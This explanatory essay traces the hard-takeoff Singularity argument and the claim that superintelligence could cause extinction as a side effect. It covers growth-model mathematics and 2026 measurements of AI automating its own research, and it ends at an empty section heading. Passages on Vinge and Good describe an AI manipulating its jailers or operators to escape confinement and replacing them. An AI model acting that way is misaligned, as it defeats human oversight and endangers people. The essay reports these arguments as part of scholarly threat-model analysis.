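# The hard-takeoff Singularity and the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction through side effects

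## The argument in outline and where it came from

The hard-takeoff argument is that a machine able to do AI research could improve its own design and go from roughly human ability to superintelligence (a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field) within weeks or even hours. Such a machine could then kill everyone as an unintended side effect. Transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the biological limits of human life through technology, developed the argument in the 1990s and 2000s, along with the first researchers on AI risk. They used the term "Singularity" for the point at which machines smarter than people take over technological progress, so that earlier ways of predicting the future fail.

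The argument runs in five steps.

1. A machine becomes good at improving AI.
2. Its improvements speed up further improvement. Each better version makes the next one easier or faster to reach, which is what "recursive self-improvement" means. If machine intelligence then rises rapidly and at an accelerating rate, the result is an intelligence explosion.
3. The machine gains decisive power before people can respond.
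4. Its goal gives no weight to people. The final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, contains neither care for human beings nor any hatred of them.
5. Pursuing that goal destroys what people need to live. Human deaths are then a side effect, a change in the world that the system causes without aiming at it.

The argument for extinction requires a machine that is both very powerful and indifferent to people. Operators can switch off a weak machine with an indifferent goal and try again, and most of the early authors hoped for a very powerful machine that gives weight to people. Speed matters mainly because it removes the chance to notice a bad goal and correct it. In a slower version of the argument, machines accumulate power through ordinary economic means as they take over a growing share of the work. This version still requires an indifferent goal, but not an intelligence explosion.

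### Good and Vinge

Nearly every later account starts from a passage by the British mathematician Irving John Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later authors date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, and the film director Stanley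 Kubrick consulted him.

By Good's definition, the machine beats people at everything, so it also beats them at designing machines. He then said that better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion, but he gave no reason in the passage why each round of improvement should be as large as the last, or come as soon.

Good's paper was at most partly a warning. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Gizmodo points out that retellings almost always leave this sentence out. In his most famous line, Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation on the History of Information page ends just before those words.

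Parts of the idea were older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), written for the discussion site LessWrong, gives a timeline of early writing on AI as a catastrophic risk. It includes a 1949 lecture in which John von Neumann described automata that build other automata. He said that automata below a critical level of complexity produce simpler ones, but that those above it can produce more complex ones, in a process that could become explosive. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. By 1959 Good had described the intelligence explosion, with utopia and extermination as the possible outcomes, and concluded that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he considered the obvious remedy of cutting the power. He argued that a machine that advises its owners could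 recommend who should operate it, make sure those operators were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the event its usual name, the Singularity. He used the word in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and explained the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he described three other routes: large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI.

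Vinge argued that the change would be fast by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run a "what if" in their heads. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap between themselves and us similar to the one between us and animals. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after such machines appeared.

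Vinge's larger contribution was to the third step, the loss of control. He argued that confining a superintelligent machine would fail. If you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. He also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour more dangerous machines. He thought a ban would fail too, because each advance in automation brings such a great advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

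Vinge named physical extinction as one possible outcome but said it might not be the scariest. To suggest what could be worse, he pointed to the different ways people treat animals. He did not describe a machine that uses up the planet in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal. He also said it would count against him if hardware progress leveled off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the growing complexity of their own work. In that case, nothing would ever "wake up" and there would be no runaway.

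### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Much of the argument's later development took place by e-mail. The Extropians, a transhumanist movement that looked to technology to end ageing and extend human abilities, opened their mailing list in 1991. lukeprog credits the list with many of the ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later developed in public. The early archive is closed because subscribers had agreed to keep it private. lukeprog first put the cut-off at 1998, but conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after a reader found posts from 1996 and 1997. Because the first years are missing, it is hard to say who first combined the idea of an intelligence explosion with that of an AI whose goal is indifferent to humans.

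Yudkowsky later ran his own mailing list, SL4, where the Singularity was the usual subject. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale on which he ranked ideas about the future by how disorienting people find them. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to bring the Singularity about sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence, and he turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits people without harming them and stays that way as it improves itself.

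The last two steps took their familiar form in a statement of the Singularity Institute's views. The Institute dismissed as science fiction the idea that machines would come to resent their low status and rebel. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", it said the more plausible danger was that human survival requires scarce resources for which an AI may have other uses. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already mentioned in passing a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle a mathematical conjecture, but he gave it as a sceptic's example and thought people raised such stories too often.

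Most of these people wanted the Singularity to happen. An Extropian coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept, and the word soon came to mean someone who works to bring the event about. Yudkowsky hoped for a "Transition Guide", an AI that would develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through to whatever came next. He once briefly described a good outcome as including an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity. He thought the benefits of success and the damage from failure both grew with the power of the machine, without any upper limit. The fear came out of the hope, because anyone who believed that a machine could abolish death within a few years of its creation had already accepted that it would be powerful enough to end the species.

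### How fast is a hard takeoff?

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff is too fast for society to react to, while a soft takeoff spreads over years or decades. Authors agree on this distinction but give very different figures for the speeds involved.

In 2001 Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as one that takes "weeks or hours" and a slow one as one that takes "months or years". Six years later Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, reported guesses for a hard takeoff that ranged from a few milliseconds to weeks or months. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* gives "minutes, days, or months". Some later authors extend the limit to a few years, arguing that even this might be too little time for society to react properly. A six-month takeoff is slow by Yudkowsky's definition and hard by almost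 everyone else's, so two people can make the same forecast and disagree about whether it describes a hard takeoff. Evidence that a two-year takeoff is plausible also does very little to show that a two-week one is.

In 2001, Yudkowsky included the figure of weeks or hours in a table of assumptions that a careful designer should make. He compared the designer's task to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. A designer of Friendly AI should likewise plan for the fastest takeoff. He also thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. His default scenario was a single seed AI, an AI designed to understand and rewrite itself, and he cited its capacity for self-improvement, the speed of transistors compared with neurons, and the option of adding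 more hardware. He gave no calculation with the number and referred readers to a companion essay for the theory.

Bugaj and Goertzel add a test that doesn't depend on a number. In their soft takeoff, the system grows slowly enough for people to keep interacting with it, so they can continue to teach and correct it. In a hard takeoff, everything depends on the state of the system at launch. This test is closer to what the extinction argument requires, since a takeoff matters to that argument only if it is too fast for people to correct the system. LessWrong reports that Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec both preferred a soft takeoff for similar reasons, considering it safer and easier to engineer.

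Writers often treat the speed of takeoff and the number of actors as a single question. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, describes a soft takeoff as one in which many sectors of society adjust together to incremental advances, and contrasts it with a single project that "goes foom". He expected a soft takeoff but did not rule out the other kind. A very fast takeoff could also involve many actors. For example, ten rival companies could all reach superintelligence within the same month, leaving no single machine in charge.

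### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The word itself has carried at least three ideas, and Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that they conflict with one another.

Good's idea is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces more intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied instead on the long exponential growth of computing. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the term "Singularity" to a wide public. He forecast human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. On an exponential curve each doubling takes as long as the one before, whereas in a runaway each takes less time. Kurzweil's trend lines also continue largely unchanged after machines become smarter than people.

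Vinge's Singularity is a limit on prediction, the point where "our models must be discarded". He first noticed it among science fiction writers, who found they could no longer write plausible stories about the far future. He quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of "some essential singularity" in human history, but remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought a Singularity required superhuman intelligence. His essay attributes the unpredictability to Good's loop.

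The hard-takeoff argument depends on the self-improvement loop. Smooth exponential growth can also transform the world, but each doubling takes the same time, so governments and engineers have some chance of anticipating the next one. The argument also has to limit its claim that people can't predict what lies beyond the Singularity, because otherwise they can't predict that it will bring human extinction. Its defenders have to hold that a few things about a superintelligence stay predictable, above all that it will pursue its goal effectively and will need matter and energy to do so.

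The term "singularity" returned to public debate in 2026, when people who run AI companies began applying it to the present. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made a similar claim. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the financial services firm Stripe, dated its start to 1 January, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. These dates fall inside Vinge's window, and some of the same companies are warning about the pace of their own work. But Altman also described a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's Singularity than to Good's. Such an exponential could continue for years without a runaway. Whether AI systems have begun to speed up their own improvement in the way Good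 described is a separate question, which can now be checked against laboratory records.

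## How self-improvement could feed on itself

In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky gave a reason why each round of improvement should come sooner than the last, which Good had not done. He used a short calculation, and much of the later theory amounts to checking its assumptions.

### A sum that comes to four years

Yudkowsky started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and treated it as a doubling of computing speed. Human engineers, whose brains run at a fixed speed, set that pace. Once machines with human-level ability do the engineering, each faster chip also speeds up the machines designing the next one. A doubling still takes two years of work, but these are subjective years, meaning years as the machines experience them.

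The first doubling after human level therefore takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An endless series of doublings fits into four years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds the same series in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

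Most of the change comes at the end. After three years and nine months, the machines run at 16 times human speed. They pass 1,000 times human speed about a day and a half before the four years are up. The whole process takes twice as long as the first doubling, so if that took two weeks, the process would take four weeks. If the first doubling takes two years, only the final stretch is a hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense of weeks or hours.

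The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each one takes k times as much work as the one before. The machines have doubled their speed in the meantime, so each interval is k/2 times as long as the last. The intervals shrink if k is below 2, stay equal if k is 2, and grow if k is above 2. For k = 1.5, they are 2 years, 1.5 years, about 1.1 years and so on. They sum to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 years, so the calculated speed still reaches infinity in a finite time.

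### The growth model and its threshold

Economists have a more general version. It comes from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones, which several recent papers adapt to AI. Let Q be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Quality then rises at the rate

dQ/dt = c × E^λ × Q^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 or less, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the software gets better. Dividing λ by β gives the returns parameter r, which is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research put into it.

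As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does the research, E rises in proportion to Q, because software that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of the same computers. With the number of computers held constant, the equation becomes

dQ/dt = c × Q^(1+λ−β)

with a new constant c. The percentage growth rate of Q now rises as Q rises, provided that λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r is above 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 for both numbers, though they otherwise differ: with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns parameter is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.)

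If each doubling takes k times the work of the last, r equals 1 ÷ log₂k, so the threshold at k = 2 is the same as the threshold at r = 1. The table varies k and keeps the first interval at two years.

| Work per doubling, compared with the last (k) | Returns parameter (r) | First three intervals, in years | Time for ten doublings | Sum of all intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises without limit | 2, 1, 0.5 | just under 4 years | 4 years |
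| 1.5 | 1.7 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.08 | 2, 1.9, 1.8 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | no finite sum |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 227 years | no finite sum |

Crossing the threshold is not enough for a hard takeoff. At k = 1.9 the series runs to infinity, but the first ten doublings still take 16 years, compared with 20 under ordinary exponential growth. A hard takeoff requires either r well above 1 or a short first interval. The "weeks or hours" timescale from 2001 requires a short first interval whatever the value of r.

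These models also define "quality" narrowly. Software that is twice as good does the same work with half the computing, so doubling quality gives you more researchers or faster ones, but not cleverer ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also put some of its effort into making itself cleverer.

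### What the infinity means

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capabilities will really become infinite. If a growth model reaches infinity on some date, it must stop applying by then, because something it leaves out limits growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives an example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to world population, whose growth was accelerating, and it implied an infinite population by 2026. The population did rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

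The extinction argument depends on how far growth gets before something stops it. Thorstad quotes two advocates of the intelligence explosion, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum for an explosion at two to three orders of magnitude above human level. That would be about seven to ten doublings, if we could measure intelligence on such a scale. Growth that stalled after ten doublings would not be infinite, but it would be enough for the extinction argument.

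Ord points out that some infinities are harmless. For example, a system's average time between mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite once it stops making them, but it may be no better at anything else.

### Seed AI and the returns on thinking

The machines in the 1996 calculation build faster chips, so they have to wait for factories. Yudkowsky's seed AI rewrites its own software, which avoids that delay if it can keep improving by making better use of computers it already has or can rent. It has to understand its own design well enough to improve it, but it doesn't have to match people in every field at the start. Each improved version then takes over the work.

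By 2013 Yudkowsky thought the Moore's law version was unimportant in practice, mostly because he expected better algorithms to bring larger gains than faster hardware. The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are. An AI can use its thinking to improve how it thinks, then do the same again with the improved version, and the returns are how much it gains each time.

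He illustrated the range of answers with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he said he did not mean it as an argument by analogy. Each neutron in the pile produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to keep growing. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same multiplication factor and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much each cycle adds.

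In what Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", an AI gains only in proportion to the logarithm of the work it invests. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908 units. Reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. At the other extreme, an AI gains a great deal from each round and can start the next one almost at once.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting high returns comes from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, he argued, natural selection should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but the later step did not take ten times as long. A designer that understood what it was doing should also do better than evolution, which has no foresight and keeps whatever random changes happen to help.

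He also pointed out that people have never been able to use the results of their thinking to rebuild their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all came from brains of essentially the same design. An AI could use the results of its thinking to make its mind larger, faster or better organised. He thought there was plenty of room for improvement, because people do science with brains that evolved mostly for dealing with other people. He also saw no reason why designing minds should get much harder just above the human level.

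Quick returns count for more than large ones if you can keep reinvesting them. In Yudkowsky's example, an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year is far worse than one that grows by 0.1% every hour, which multiplies your money by more than 6,000 over the year. An AI choosing between quick and slow improvements would rewrite its own code before it considered building a chip factory.

The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified". Nobody can measure the intelligence of extinct hominids, so we cannot say whether the later step was as large as the earlier one. The comparison counts against a steep rise in difficulty up to the human level, but we cannot use it to calculate r for AI software. The argument about reinvestment is stronger. It does not prove that returns are high, but it explains why the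 long record of steady human progress is a poor guide to what would happen if researchers could improve themselves.

Yudkowsky expected that a self-improving AI working without outside help would either get stuck early, as every AI had up to then, or break through and accelerate. He thought few would improve slowly and steadily. At AI companies today, one model helps to build the next, but people still do much of the work. His theory is compatible with slow progress under these mixed conditions, so observing such progress does little to test the theory.

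### Do faster processors mean faster progress?

In September 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's Singularity. The economist Robin Hanson, who later debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky, understood Vinge to be claiming that the rate of progress increases with the speed of the processors involved. Hanson said that history counts against this claim if economic growth is a fair measure of progress. Progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although the human brain ran no faster, and it hardly sped up during the twentieth century, although computers became vastly faster.

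Finney (1998), a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still contribute too little to have a noticeable effect. People were still doing nearly all the thinking, judging by the total power of human brains and computers, but computers would dominate that total in a few decades. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, problem-solving ability could grow with computing power, to thousands and later billions of times its 1998 level.

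Hanson answered that even if total computing power was the right measure, its existing growth rate implied a doubling about every two years, and he was not sure that this was as fast as Vinge had in mind. But he assumed that computing power would keep growing at that rate after machines came to dominate the economy, an assumption Yudkowsky had dropped in 1996. Yudkowsky later challenged Kurzweil on the same point. A chart of Kurzweil's showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky said that if engineers set the pace, faster engineers should beat the old trend. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the engineering might get harder at the same rate as the engineers got better. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence, equivalent to k staying at exactly 2.

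Hanson's observation about the past century is harder to answer. Finney could explain it by a threshold, in which people limit the speed of the whole process as long as they do the thinking, however fast their tools become. The feedback model also implies a threshold, since the feedback starts only when AI does research. But then we can't infer much from the years before the threshold about what happens after it.

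Vinge joined the discussion near the end. When asked to bet, he said the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from many small connected computers. His second choice was no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the speed of change but was unwilling to defend them.

### Chess ratings

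The computer scientist Edward Felten based a more precise objection on computer chess. For decades, the inputs to chess programs grew exponentially, while the ratings of the best programs rose roughly linearly. If exponentially growing inputs produce only steady gains, a machine that uses its gains to improve itself further should soon slow down.

To generalise the point, Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling grew linearly while computing power grew exponentially. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period, and explain what that means.

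Part of the chess objection depends on how chess strength is measured. The usual Elo rating is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten every decade. Its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially, so the same games fit both descriptions. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially.

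Better algorithms also made chess programs stronger, even on slower hardware. According to Yudkowsky, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a desktop processor that did about a fifth as many operations per second.

Neither reply meets Thorstad's demand for a suitable measure or shows that self-improvement would accelerate. A chess program doesn't write chess programs, so its rating on any scale can't tell us how much a better AI would speed up the search for the next one. Exponential hardware trends alone don't establish that an intelligence explosion would happen, nor can sceptics rule one out because progress follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

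### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad's other main argument is that research gets harder as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where you catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty drugs approved by American regulators. In the 2000s, it yielded less than one. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by putting far more labour and capital into it. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers would not help, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

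He is right that the difficulty would remain, but the growth model already accounts for it through β, and growth still accelerates as long as r is above 1. Thorstad's own semiconductor figures imply an r well above 1. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If the work for each doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, each took only about 14 per cent more work than the one before. That makes k about 1.14 and r about 5. This is a rough calculation about chips, which also need factories and capital, so it can't be applied to AI software. It does show that a feedback loop can accelerate despite a large fall in research productivity.

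Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a task without limit but not the last tenth, the whole task becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the last tenth might be building chip plants, generating power or waiting for experiments to finish. This objection is a bigger problem for the simple model than the one about ideas, because in that model research effort rises in full proportion to the quality of the software.

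Thorstad also distinguishes local from global evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the intelligence explosion partly by arguing that a modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the early days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. In the model, k could start below 2 and rise above it later. Advocates need k to stay low for the seven to ten doublings that Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum implies. That is a demanding assumption, though far less demanding than the endless series in the mathematics.

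### When the loop sustains itself

Recent theory tries to say exactly which conditions have to hold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the disputed terms and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration". They mean that AI makes its own progress speed up while everything from outside, such as human researchers and computers for training, stays constant. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter definition than the usual one.) They find that acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

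- the returns parameter r, which they call the return to R&D
- the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable
- the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient

The simple model assumes that the last two numbers multiply to 1. If they multiply to only 0.5, because better AI speeds up some parts of research but not others, then r has to be above 2 for the acceleration to continue. An r of 1.5 would give a product of 0.75, and the acceleration would die away. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because AI could take over all of AI research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is still below the threshold but getting stronger.

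Limited computing power can weaken the loop in more than one place. Researchers need computers to test their ideas about AI software. If the AI researchers become ten times better while the stock of computers stays the same, they may spend most of their time waiting for results. The second number in the list then falls as the AI improves, and a loop that started above the threshold can drop below it. Nobody knows how far researchers could make up for the missing computers by choosing their experiments better.

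Computing also matters when companies put the new algorithms to use. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones, whereas most models assume that it helps equally at every scale. They illustrate the possible effect with an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing without more computing.

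They also give a reason why the limit might be less strict than this. Companies have been increasing their computing power for years, so their researchers have had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of machines would look for other methods, and might find ways to get more out of small training runs. We can't tell from the past record how much there is to find, because few people with large budgets have had to look.

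AI may also speed up only some parts of its own design. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing a system needs. If AI reduces the computing for one to almost nothing and can't improve the other, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. An observer in the middle of one could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

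A slower loop runs through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computers, which make AI more capable. This loop can ease the limit on computing power and could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself. But the need for construction, power supplies and customers slows it down, so it fits a takeoff over years better than one over weeks.

Even a successful self-improvement loop might not improve the abilities that the extinction argument depends on. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Progress on the narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones lag behind, particularly where the broad ones depend on data that AI research doesn't produce. A machine that was superhuman only at making training runs cheaper would not be a superintelligence,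 though it might discover a method that led to one.

Ord points out that improvement comes in rounds, not continuously as the equations above assume, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the length of one round the "generation time". It might be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a new training run and decades for a new way of manufacturing chips. The shortest rounds also offer the least improvement, because an agent that rewrites only the software around it soon exhausts the possible gains.

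Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if rounds of self-improvement get shorter so quickly that their total length stays below some fixed limit, however many there are. The improvements must also add up without limit, but they need not get larger. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity by a finite date, however much capability increases in each round. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of a round can get arbitrarily close to zero. He therefore expects that growth could at most be faster than exponential for a while, without heading for infinity.

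A minimum generation time removes the infinity but not necessarily the hard takeoff. If no round in the 1996 series can take less than a month, the intervals become 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, followed by one month each. The first ten doublings then take 51.5 months instead of 48, and the next ten take ten months. Growth is then an ordinary exponential, but still fast enough to improve machines a thousandfold in less than a year.

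Ord describes a similar path in phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens each round of improvement, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then levels off at some limit. His equations don't determine how high that limit is. Measurements over a short period can't settle whether an explosion is under way, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation times behave later. Ord also warns against taking comfort from the fact that progress wouldn't become infinite. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, there would be no runaway, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

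## What measurements of AI research show about the feedback loop

In 2026, AI companies began to publish detailed figures on the automation of their own research. The figures measure different things. AI may do a large share of the research work, this may make research faster, and faster research may produce AI that speeds up research still further. Only the last is the feedback loop that Good described.

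An AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research. Suppose engineers write as much code as before, and an AI adds four lines for every one of theirs. The AI then writes 80 per cent of the code, but if its lines are of little use, research is hardly any faster. Research can also speed up once and then hold a constant pace, without compounding.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though the company warned that this rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also said it had not reached full recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI designing and building its own successor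 without people.

In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Leading work is closer to doing research than writing code is, but people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26 per cent was.

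In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, since the company could have used those computers for something else. But they found no data on how large the share is at any laboratory, and OpenAI's could still be small if it started near zero.

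OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI did the measuring itself, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The writer Ramez Naam saw a flat trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

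Outsiders have rarely tested AI on whole research projects. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show why counting completed engineering tasks can overstate how much research AI has taken over.

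Results from tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on their own models are similarly uneven. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. The models' judgement may also be improving. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

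### What researchers say about their own speed

People who use AI at work report much larger gains in surveys than any measurement of progress shows. Technical workers in a 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers estimated about 4 times with Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's most capable internal model put the gain at around 12 times, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

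A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust such answers. Its abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. The tools are now far better, so we can't use the slowdown as an estimate for today, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool is saving them time.

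METR (2026) criticised Anthropic on this point in a May review of the company's February risk report. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed them poorly. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The twelvefold figure has the same weaknesses. It comes from informal Slack polls, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff gave their answers little thought, and a gain for one person does not speed up the company by the same amount, because a researcher who can write an experiment twelve times faster still has to wait for it to run.

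### The pace of progress at Anthropic

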